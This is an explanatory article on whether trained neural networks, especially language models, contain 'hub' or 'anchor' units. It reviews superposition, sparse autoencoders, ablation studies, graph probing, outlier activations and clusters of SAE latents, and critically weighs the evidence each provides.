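# Hub and anchor units in trained neural networks

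## What would make a unit a hub or an anchor?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers used in that arithmetic. Researchers sometimes call an element of a trained network a "hub" because many others attach to it, or an "anchor" because training has tied it to a concept around which related concepts may settle. Neither word has a fixed meaning, and people apply them to different kinds of elements and at least four kinds of attachment.

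### Neurons, directions and dictionary entries

The neuron is the obvious element to start with. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer of $n$ neurons produces $n$ activations, which can be treated as a single arrow in $n$-dimensional space, called the activation vector.

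A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat features as directions in activation space, so that features with strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ add up to the activation vector $x = f_1W_1 + f_2W_2 + \dots$. It is harder to say which properties count as features. They considered counting any function of the input, then any property that a person can understand, but worked with properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They call this definition slightly circular and warn against settling on one too early.

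A neuron is a direction that lies along one axis, and whether that axis means anything depends on the layer. Where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, the axes are special, and features have some tendency to line up with them. The residual stream of a transformer (the running hidden state that each layer reads from and writes to) has no such built-in axes, because one can transform every vector in it, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and get the same model in different coordinates. There is therefore no prior reason to expect a single coordinate in the residual stream to be a hub.

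In a local code, one neuron stands for one concept and an observer can interpret it alone. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* gives the usual definition of a distributed code, in which a pattern over several neurons represents each concept and each neuron helps represent more than one concept. A single network can contain both. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network has no pure car neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic, and language models contain many of them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites one count, an average of 3.6 identifiable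 patterns per neuron in a small language model.

One explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the standard toy model in two equations:

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b)$$

The list $f$ holds the strengths of $M$ features, and the columns of $W$ are their directions. The vector $x$ has only $N < M$ entries, and $f'$ is the attempt to recover $f$. The off-diagonal entries of $W^{\top}W$ are the inner products between pairs of feature directions, and any nonzero one is interference between two features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that the positive off-diagonal entries are the harmful ones, because they can make a feature seem present when it is absent.

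Elhage and colleagues trained such a model on five features of unequal importance and gave it two dimensions. With dense features, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it kept all five, as a regular pentagon. The arithmetic of the pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Neighbouring arrows of length 1 have an inner product of about 0.31, and all other pairs −0.81. If one feature is on, its neighbours each read 0.31. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets them to zero, and the true feature still reads 0.69. If two features that are not neighbours are on, the one between them reads 0.62 and the two active features fall to 0.19, so after the bias and ReLU only the absent feature is left. The pentagon therefore works as long as features that are not neighbours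 are rarely on together.

Features that are dense, important or need low error tend to get cleaner directions, which they share less with other features, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Rare features can be packed together with less error. A general feature such as "animal" is present more often than "poodle", so it should get a cleaner direction for that reason alone, whether or not other features cluster around it.

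If activations really are sparse sums of overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train for this purpose. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, assume that $x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. The encoder and decoder are

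$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d,$$

with the directions $d_i$ as the columns of $W_d$. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations that pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of the resulting dictionary, with its activation on a given input, is a latent. Bricken and colleagues took a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its middle layer, trained on 8 billion activation vectors, and built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They stayed agnostic on whether a model is composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. A latent is in any case something one can point to, and so it counts as a unit alongside neurons and coordinates.

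Activations show which units are active together, but finding out what depends on what requires intervention. Ablation removes a unit or a direction, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to zero, to see what the network can no longer do. Suppression does this at inference without changing the weights. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the activation vector $x$ with $x - (v\cdot x)v$. Steering strengthens a feature by adding a multiple of its direction, giving $x + \alpha v$. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, an experimenter can silence or stimulate any neuron and test the network on any input, but single neurons have no consistent relation to behaviour.

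Some researchers also question whether directions are the right unit. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, and the network classified it as a cheetah. They propose that the basic unit should instead be a region of activation space within which the network acts as one linear map. Some features may need more than one dimension. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives days of the week as a possible example. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days may form one continuous feature. A cluster of latents that fire together might therefore have a hub, or it might be a single feature split across several latents.

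### Where the idea comes from

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"*, traces the name to a parable that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in 1967, though Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, dates it to 1969. Barwich considers the idea a failure, partly because it lacked direct evidence but mainly because it blurred the differences between rival causal explanations of how cells encode a stimulus, which hid alternatives. It was also never clear whether such a cell would respond to one particular grandmother or any grandmother, or to sight alone or smell as well.

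The word "hub" has a closer precedent in the hub-and-spoke account of semantic memory. *The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) reviews this account, in which separate "spoke" regions handle vision, sound, speech and so on, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes connects them. In one influential version, the hub contains no semantic features of its own and represents only how similar concepts are to one another, so damage to it erodes knowledge of every kind of thing, whichever sense is involved.

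The concept of a prototype comes from the psychology of categories. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of items such as chairs, apples and trucks. They found that the items people rate as most typical share the most attributes with the rest of their category. Hardly any attribute belonged to all twenty members of a category, so an item can be a prototype by sharing different attributes with different members.

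### Four kinds of attachment

A co-activation hub is a unit whose activity correlates or co-occurs with that of many other units across inputs. Studies that draw correlation graphs of a language model's neurons look for hubs of this sort. Rosch and Mervis's measure is similar, since it scores an item by how many members of its category share each of its attributes. The claim that a unit is a co-activation hub fails if the links disappear on another reasonable collection of inputs, or after correcting for how often each unit is active. The claim can still hold if ablating the unit leaves its supposed partners unchanged, because correlation doesn't imply influence.

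A wiring hub is a unit that affects many others through its weights, or that many others affect. Olah and colleagues use "client" for a later neuron that relies on a particular earlier one, as a circle detector relies on curve detectors. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors draw mainly on simpler detectors of curves and lines, and they feed detectors of complex and three-dimensional shapes in the next layer. They also have many small connections to other features, so the number of clients depends on how strong a connection must be to count. A unit that ranks as a wiring hub at only one cut-off is a poor candidate, and so is one whose ablation changes none of its supposed clients. Polysemantic neurons make clients even harder to count, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible links.

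A parent feature includes its more specific children, so it is present whenever any of them is, as "animal" is whenever "dog" is, but the reverse need not hold. A child that is active while its parent is inactive would be evidence against this relation. This cannot happen for properties of the world, since every poodle is a dog, but it can happen for latents, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic distinguishes a latent's specificity, the chance that the concept is present given that the latent fires, from its sensitivity, the chance that the latent fires given that the concept is present, which has proved harder to measure. If an "animal" latent does not fire for a poodle, the network may not represent poodles as animals, or the latent may only miss some animals. Feature splitting and absorption, two known effects in SAEs, leave gaps of this kind.

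Finally there is the anchor, which someone puts in place on purpose. During training, a researcher assigns a direction, a subspace or a unit to a concept, as in the method called Sparse Concept Anchoring. It is one thing for the concept to sit where the researcher put it, and this fails if the assigned direction does not respond to the concept, or if the network represents the concept just as well without it. It is another for related concepts to settle nearby. Attachment in that sense means closeness in activation space, and evidence against it would be that "dog" ends up no closer to an anchored "cat" than "car" does, or that the same neighbours turn up in a network trained without the anchor. (Identifiability theory, which asks when data determine a model's hidden factors, uses "anchor feature" for something else: an observed variable that depends on exactly one hidden factor.)

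Bricken and colleagues tried to give every concept its own neuron by training networks with very sparse activations, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. A small calculation illustrates their explanation. Take one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This calculation uses the loss function that language models use, and Bricken and colleagues note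 that other losses need not have this effect.

### Five features and six pictures

A made-up example shows how far the four definitions can come apart. Suppose a network has five units, each of which responds perfectly to one feature, and six pictures produce these activations:

| Picture | animal | dog | poodle | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle in a car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle and cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
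| Terrier and cat in a car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For activations of 0 and 1, the correlation between units A and B is

$$r = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(6-n_A)\,n_B(6-n_B)}}$$

where $n_{11}$ counts the pictures with both units on, $n_{00}$ those with neither, $n_{10}$ and $n_{01}$ those with only A or only B, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ all the pictures with A on and with B on. For dog and poodle this gives $(2\cdot3 - 1\cdot0)/\sqrt{3\cdot3\cdot2\cdot4} \approx 0.71$. Averaging each unit's correlations with the other four produces the first column of figures below. The activations settle the next two columns as well. The last two need information that no picture contains, so suppose that the next layer has eight units, that the weights out of "car" are large for six of them, and that before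 training the researcher reserved a direction for "cat".

| Unit | Mean correlation | Times active together with another unit | Child features | Large outgoing weights | Place fixed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.19 | 10 | 3 | 2 | no |
| dog | **0.46** | 9 | 1 | 3 | no |
| poodle | 0.26 | 6 | 0 | 1 | no |
| cat | 0.11 | 7 | 0 | 2 | **yes** |
| car | −0.11 | 6 | 0 | **6** | no |

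The co-activation hub is "dog", the parent feature with the most children is "animal", the wiring hub is "car" and the anchor is "cat". The choice of co-activation hub also depends on the measure. "Animal" leads "dog" 10 to 9 when we count how often units are active together, but its mean correlation is less than half that of "dog". "Animal" is on in five of the six pictures, so knowing that it is on gives little information about what else is in the picture. These pictures were deliberately chosen so that dogs appear alongside everything else. A real collection of inputs also has biases, which are harder to see.

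### Central, important, organising

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of either word, and much of the confusion comes from conflating claims that need different evidence. Calling a unit central is a claim about a graph, and whether it is true depends on which links are chosen. Calling a unit important to the network is a claim about how much ablating it harms performance. In the example, "car" has the lowest mean correlation of the five, but removing it could still do the most damage. The claim that a unit organises related features is stronger than either, because it means that those features would be different, or would lie somewhere else, without the unit.

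Neuroscience has had trouble with the same distinctions. The hub-and-spoke account rests largely on what patients lose when a region decays. *Left Anterior Temporal Lobe and Bilateral Anterior Cingulate Cortex Are Semantic Hub Regions* reports that researchers had rarely checked whether the supposed hubs were central in a measured network, and it compares how connected regions are with how brain-damaged patients perform. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes cells that respond to only 1–3% of the pictures shown, including one that fired 45% of its spikes in a session to a photograph of Stonehenge. This selectivity does not show that recognition depends on the cell. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) found no reported case of a patient who had lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, and takes this as evidence that such cells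 have no causal role of their own.

The best-known of these neurons responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, when Aniston was not in the picture. Related concepts can evidently share a cell, but this doesn't show that the cell keeps them together. In an artificial network, one can test that stronger claim directly by retraining the network with the unit moved or left out and checking whether the related features end up somewhere else.

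## Do language models depend on a few highly connected neurons?

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each step. Each unit has an activation at every token, so its activations over a whole text form a time series. Neuroscientists turn similar series from brain scans into graphs by linking regions whose activity rises and falls together. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do the same with language models in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*. They use this method, called graph probing, to search for co-activation hubs.

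### How graph probing finds a hub

Zheng and colleagues run a model on a text of 256 to 1,024 tokens and record the hidden state at one layer. Let $h_{ik}$ be the activation of unit $i$ at token $k$, and $\bar h_i$ its average over the text. The Pearson correlation between units $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)(h_{jk}-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{ik}-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (h_{jk}-\bar h_j)^2}}$$

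Each unit becomes a node in the graph, and each correlation becomes the weight of an edge. The degree of a unit is the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with all other units: $d_i = \sum_{j \neq i} |r_{ij}|$. The units with the highest degree are the hubs.

Here is a made-up example with three units and four tokens:

| Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
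| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

All three units average zero, so the correlation between A and B is $(4+0+4+0)/(\sqrt{8}\sqrt{16}) \approx 0.71$. It is the same between B and C, and 0 between A and C. The degrees are therefore 0.71 for A, 1.41 for B and 0.71 for C, which makes B the hub. But B is only the sum of A and C, which are uncorrelated with each other. Multiplying all of B's activations by 1,000 would change none of these figures, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

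Zheng and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the hidden state. GPT-2 has 768 per layer, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have between 896 and 5,120. The residual stream has no built-in axes, so the same model in rotated coordinates would have a different correlation graph and possibly different hubs. If the same few coordinates keep appearing as hubs anyway, something in training must have singled them out.

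### What the graph predicts

The first use of the graph was to predict how well the model would do on the text. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

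For each model, Zheng and colleagues built about 10,000 graphs and trained a second network, the probe, to estimate perplexity from the graph alone. The probe starts with a learned list of numbers for every unit, mixes each list with those of the other units in proportion to their correlations, and pools the results into one estimate. They trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. In their January 2026 revision, the probes explain about 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity ($R^2$), compared with about 40% for probes on the activations. With only the strongest 1% of edges, predicted and actual perplexity still correlated above 0.71.

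This shows that the pattern of correlations carries information, but it doesn't show that hubs matter. In GPT-2, texts with very different perplexities had similar degree distributions and similar total connectivity, so the probes pick up something subtler than hub strength. The probes also worked on a model after only 8 steps of training, when it had learned hardly any language. Perhaps the graph partly reflects properties of the text itself, such as repetitiveness, that would make the text easier or harder for almost any model to predict.

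The comparison with activations may not always be fair either. In a separate experiment on telling true answers from false ones, the graph probes beat activation probes by up to 9.73 percentage points, but the activation probes received only the hidden state at the last token, whereas the graph summarised every token.

### Removing the hubs

Two other experiments provide the evidence about hubs. Zheng and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the graphs over the whole dataset, took the 50 units with the highest degree, and checked how often each was also a hub in the graph of a single text. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every text. Chance can't explain this, since 50 units are under 6% of the layer in the smaller model.

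They then set 1% of the units in the middle layer to zero at every token, in five Qwen2.5 models, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. That comes to about 9 units in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. Zeroing random units cost less than 1%. Zeroing the most active units cost at least 20%, and zeroing the hubs cost more than that in every model:

| Model | Drop in accuracy after zeroing the hubs | Starting accuracy at which this drop leaves 25% |
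|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% |

The last column is calculated by treating the drops as relative, meaning shares of the original accuracy. Zheng and colleagues don't specify whether the drops are relative or in percentage points, but another of their results makes relative much more likely. When they removed the quarter of units with the lowest degree from the 1.5B model, accuracy fell by 11.73% to just above 51%. The model must have started at about 63% if the drop was in points, or about 58% if it was relative. Zeroing the hubs would then leave accuracy at about 5% if the drops are in points, or 25% if they are relative. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, while a score of 5% would be hard to explain unless the model had stopped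 giving answers altogether.

If the drops are relative to starting accuracy, the 1.5B model scores at chance without its hubs. The other four probably do too, since the starting accuracies in the table look like ordinary scores for models of these sizes. If all five models end up at chance, the drop rises steadily from 45.4% to 69.8% because the larger models start with higher accuracy, which doesn't show that they depend more on their hubs.

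Low-degree units matter far less than high-degree ones. Removing the 10% of units with the lowest degree from the 1.5B model reduced its performance by 2.86%, and the pruned models stayed above chance until half of the low-degree units were gone. Degree is therefore a useful guide to which units can be removed, at least in these models.

However, setting a unit to zero is a bigger change for some units than for others. The change is small if the unit's activation is usually near zero, but zeroing a unit that is usually near 50 gives later layers a value they never received in training. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zeroing units with replacing them by an average activation. In five of its seven models, where average activations were close to zero, the two methods produced almost the same pattern of damage, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999.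 In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Zheng and colleagues also found their largest effect in GPT-2, a 263-fold increase in perplexity after zeroing high-degree units, so some of that increase may come from using zero as the replacement value.

### Are the hubs outlier dimensions?

In many language models, a few coordinates of the hidden state take unusually large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) separates two phenomena. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that takes large values at many tokens. A massive activation is a single enormous value that appears at one coordinate and very few tokens. By one common definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them has massive activations. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an activation as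 massive if its size is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

Several findings suggest that the hubs are coordinates of these kinds. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution* reports that massive activations stay in the same coordinates whatever the input, which is also the most striking property of the hubs. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) finds that GPT-2 Medium has the same outlier coordinates for every input and at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token. The depth also matches, since *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outliers in the hidden state persist through the middle layers, where Zheng and colleagues made their cuts, and fade in the final ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five models in the ablation experiment, has extremely large activations, which reach about 8,000 according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025).

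Units can become hubs if their extreme values occur at the same tokens, but large values alone aren't enough, because correlation ignores scale. *Systematic Outliers* finds that the extreme values occur at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Suppose we add a token before the four in the example above, and both A and C jump to 20 there. Their correlation rises from 0 to 0.98, although they are still unrelated on the other four tokens. In a longer text, the spike has to be bigger to have the same effect. With 256 tokens, two otherwise unrelated units reach a correlation of about 0.5 if both spike to 16 times their usual fluctuation at the same token. If many coordinates take unusual values at the first token, they will all correlate with one another, and the same hubs will appear for every text.

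*Model Internal Sleuthing* gives some indirect support for the idea that language models depend on a few highly connected neurons. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, whereas in other models it takes hundreds. Coordinates that vary mainly along one dominant direction will rise and fall together.

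Only one of the comparisons that Zheng and colleagues report, the one with the most active units, bears on this explanation. Ablating the hubs did more damage than ablating the most active units in all five models, which is evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that the two sets are the same. The hubs could still include the outlier coordinates along with other units that spike at the same moments, because the experiment didn't test massive activations separately. One could settle the matter by leaving the first token out of the correlations, by holding the hubs at their usual values for each position instead of setting them to zero, or by repeating the ablation in Llama-3-8B or OLMo-7B, where *Model Internal Sleuthing* found no activations above about 40. Until someone does this, it seems best to assume that outliers account for a good part of the result.

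Language models do depend on a few highly connected neurons. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream serves too many purposes. It gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the usual outlier at the first token appeared in that channel too. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier stronger. The paper interprets these results as evidence that massive activations have a function.

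*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies outlier dimensions in the last layer, which are distinct from massive activations, and finds that they mostly help the model predict frequent words. A unit that makes "the" more likely affects nearly every sentence without linking concepts such as dogs and cats.

### Functional networks

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrow a different technique from neuroscience, independent component analysis. It treats recorded signals as a mixture $X = AS$ of sources $S$ that are as independent of one another as possible, just as microphones in a room record mixtures of the same voices. The matrix $A$ shows how strongly each unit takes part in each source, and units above a threshold form a functional network. The units are again coordinates, this time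 of the outputs of the MLP blocks (the part of each transformer layer that contains its neurons). GPT-2 has 9,216 of them, 768 for each of 12 layers.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the networks recur by making ten templates from a group of 100 texts and comparing them with networks from another 100 individual texts. They did this for news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They counted two networks as similar if the shared units made up more than 20% of all the units in the two networks combined. This standard is lenient, since two networks of 30 units meet it with 11 in common. GPT-2 produced 2,716 matches across the four kinds of text, Qwen2.5-3B produced 648, and ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three models, produced 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components per text are too few. That may be right, but so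 far the claim that such networks recur has good support only in GPT-2, the smallest model.

Their masking results are stronger. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic with 86% accuracy. Masking one network of 36 units reduced this to 57%, and masking another of 21 units reduced it to 66%, but masking a network of 72 units made almost no difference. For six of the ten networks, masking lowered accuracy by less than three points. Masking all ten together reduced accuracy to 56%, barely lower than masking the most damaging network alone. The sizes of the ten add up to 366 units, yet Liu and colleagues report that ten networks together make up under 2% of the model, which is fewer than 184 units. If these are the same ten, many units must belong to more than one network, and a few shared units could account for most of the lost accuracy. By contrast, masking a random 15% of all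 units left accuracy at 85%.

In the two larger models, masking ten networks reduced accuracy to exactly zero on several tasks, including CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. A model that had lost its knowledge of grammar would still guess correctly about half the time, so a score of zero means that it no longer produced a usable answer. Liu and colleagues also did not mask random units in these two models, which makes it harder to tell how much the effect depends on these particular networks.

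They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the networks and masking everything else. GPT-2 needed 1,606 units, about 17% of the total, to return to its normal accuracy on news. On the same task, Qwen2.5-3B scored 12% with the units of ten networks, 1% with those of 64, and 73% with those of 128, which is slightly above its normal score. The most important networks are therefore far from sufficient. Some of the apparent recoveries also don't show that the model can do the task. On CoLA, both larger models scored exactly 0.6913 with anything from 64 to 512 networks, which is the score for calling every sentence grammatical.

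### Sudden collapse

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, studied 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a set of between 3 and 45 units whose joint removal raises perplexity at least tenfold. In most models the rise was far greater. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose from 10 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$ after three units were removed. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity of a few hundred thousand at most, so the damaged Gemma-7B must be giving high probability to wrong tokens. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero after removal on all seven benchmarks tested, which ranged from mathematics to following instructions.

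The number of critical units doesn't scale with model size. Qwen2.5-72B has 3 and Qwen2.5-32B has 45, and disabling all 45 only raised the 32B model's perplexity from 7 to 101. The same units remained critical after fine-tuning and across different languages and kinds of text.

The collapse is also sudden. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical units and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Removing any one of them raises perplexity to 18.5 at most, and removing any three raises it to 24.9 at most. Removing all four raises it to about 1.6 million. Part of this pattern follows from the definition, because Qin and colleagues added units to the set one at a time and stopped at the first tenfold rise, so the set without its last unit had to fall below that threshold. But the definition doesn't require the loss of the last unit to multiply perplexity by more than 60,000, or every other combination of three to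 have so little effect. The four units seem to back one another up, and an experiment that removed them one at a time would have missed their combined effect.

Qin and colleagues argue that their critical units are not outliers, since the collapse looks the same at three levels of numerical precision. That only rules out rounding errors, because an activation of 8,000 is an outlier at any precision. Most of the critical units lie in the early and late layers, at the point where an MLP block writes its result back into the residual stream, and *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution* finds that massive activations first appear in the MLP block of the first layer. However, masking up to 1,000 of the most active units in the three largest models raised perplexity only modestly, which suggests that the critical units are not just those with the biggest activations. But *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*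 (2026) identifies units that stay highly active across many different tasks and reports that removing a very small subset of them makes the model collapse. The two results may not conflict, since the effect evidently depends heavily on how one measures "highly active".

These units are important in the sense of the first section, but Qin and colleagues did not select them for their connections, so their results can't show that the units are central. In *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, Stahlberg and Kumar found that neurons whose outgoing connections differ widely in strength matter more to performance than those with uniform connections. By this measure, a hub in the weights that affected everything downstream equally would be one of the less important neurons.

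### Do related features depend on the same units?

The evidence supports dependence on a few units, but showing that those units organise concepts would require more selective effects. If a unit organised the features for animals, removing it should harm performance on questions about animals more than on questions about cars. An ablation that makes the model fail every test can't reveal this difference. Such a collapse is equally consistent with a unit that organises concepts and one that keeps activations within the range later layers can process. None of these experiments retrained a model without its hubs to see whether related features would form elsewhere.

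Zheng and colleagues report a hub unit in the twelfth layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they fixed single units to values between −2 and 2, this one changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and mathematics as in the social sciences. Its effect is at least selective, but they found it by testing units one at a time, and the largest ratio among several hundred units will be high partly by chance, so it needs checking on new questions. They call the result preliminary. Their average graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering are also more alike (correlations above 0.98) than any of these is to the graph for law (below 0.95). Related subjects evidently produce related patterns of co-activation, but shared vocabulary could explain this, and it doesn't require a hub. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* also reports hubs among learned features, which are easier to interpret than coordinates.

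*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* claims that related abilities share units, but it tests this only for grammar, which is narrower than testing it for concepts. Replacing the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon with an average activation lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.88%, compared with 5.82% for random units. Only about two points of the drop therefore came from losing those particular units, and the rest came from losing 1% of the units at all.

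The groups in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) are more specific. Nine neurons in seven layers serve the plural "-s", another nine serve the choice between "there is" and "there are", and seven serve copying from earlier in the text. The experimenters tested every subset of each group on 100 prompts for which the whole group had already proved both necessary and sufficient, so the prompts were favourable. They left a further set of "always on" neurons in place throughout, which separates neurons that serve one behaviour from those that are active whatever the model is doing. The hubs found by graph probing hardly change from one text to the next, so they look much more like the "always on" neurons.

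## Do learned features gather around a central or more general feature?

The hubs that graph probing finds are coordinates of a hidden state, which rarely have a meaning individually. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) often do, so we can ask whether related features gather around a central one and what that central feature represents. The natural candidate is a parent feature. For example, if an "animal" feature is active for every dog, cat and horse, it should be at the center of a star, with the "dog", "cat" and "horse" features around it.

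### Latents that fire together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) looked for groups of related latents in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2-2b. They ran existing SAEs over samples of text and counted the tokens on which each pair of latents was active together. If two latents were active independently, with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they should both be active on a fraction $p_ip_j$ of tokens. Many pairs were active together much less often than this, and some more often.

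To turn the counts into a graph, they scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens at which both latents fire divided by the number at which at least one does:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They then deleted weak edges, raising the cut-off until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up alone, and a small fraction formed clusters. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small had between 768 and 49,152 latents. As the SAEs got wider, the clusters got smaller, and the share of latents in any cluster fell and then levelled off.

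This trend is hard to interpret by itself because the cut-off differs between SAEs, and a cap of 200 latents is 26% of the smallest dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest. However, Clarke and colleagues also found that pairs of latents that co-occur more often than expected by chance become less common as the SAE widens, and that comparison doesn't depend on the cut-off.

Another method groups latents by how similar their directions are, regardless of when they fire. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* does this with an algorithm that can leave latents unassigned. The algorithm clustered fewer than 10% of latents in every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and at most about 35% in GPT-2 Small. By either method, most latents have no close group.

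Jaccard similarity also gives a parent feature low scores with children that fire much less often. Suppose "animal" fires at 10,000 tokens and "poodle" at 100 of them. "Poodle" never appears without "animal", but their similarity is 100/10,000, or 0.01. Clarke and colleagues chose the measure partly to discount pairs like this, in which one latent's tokens contain the other's. The measure also limits how many strong edges a hub can have. If the spokes never fire together, each overlaps with a different part of the hub's tokens, so the hub's edges can't add up to more than 1. The edges can average at most 0.14 with seven spokes, and 0.02 with fifty. A very general parent with many children would therefore be among the first hubs to disappear when weak edges are removed.

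In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues excluded special tokens, including the one that starts every text, because activity at that token linked so many latents that the cut-off had to be very high.

### What the central latents encode

The clearest hub appears in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, in a cluster of eight latents for the days of the week. Seven are spokes, one for each day. The eighth is the hub, which fires when the name of a day has no space in front of it. Language models treat "Monday" with and without a leading space as different tokens. On a token without the space, the hub and the latent for that day are about equally active. The hub's activity in the cluster reveals this role, although it looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone.

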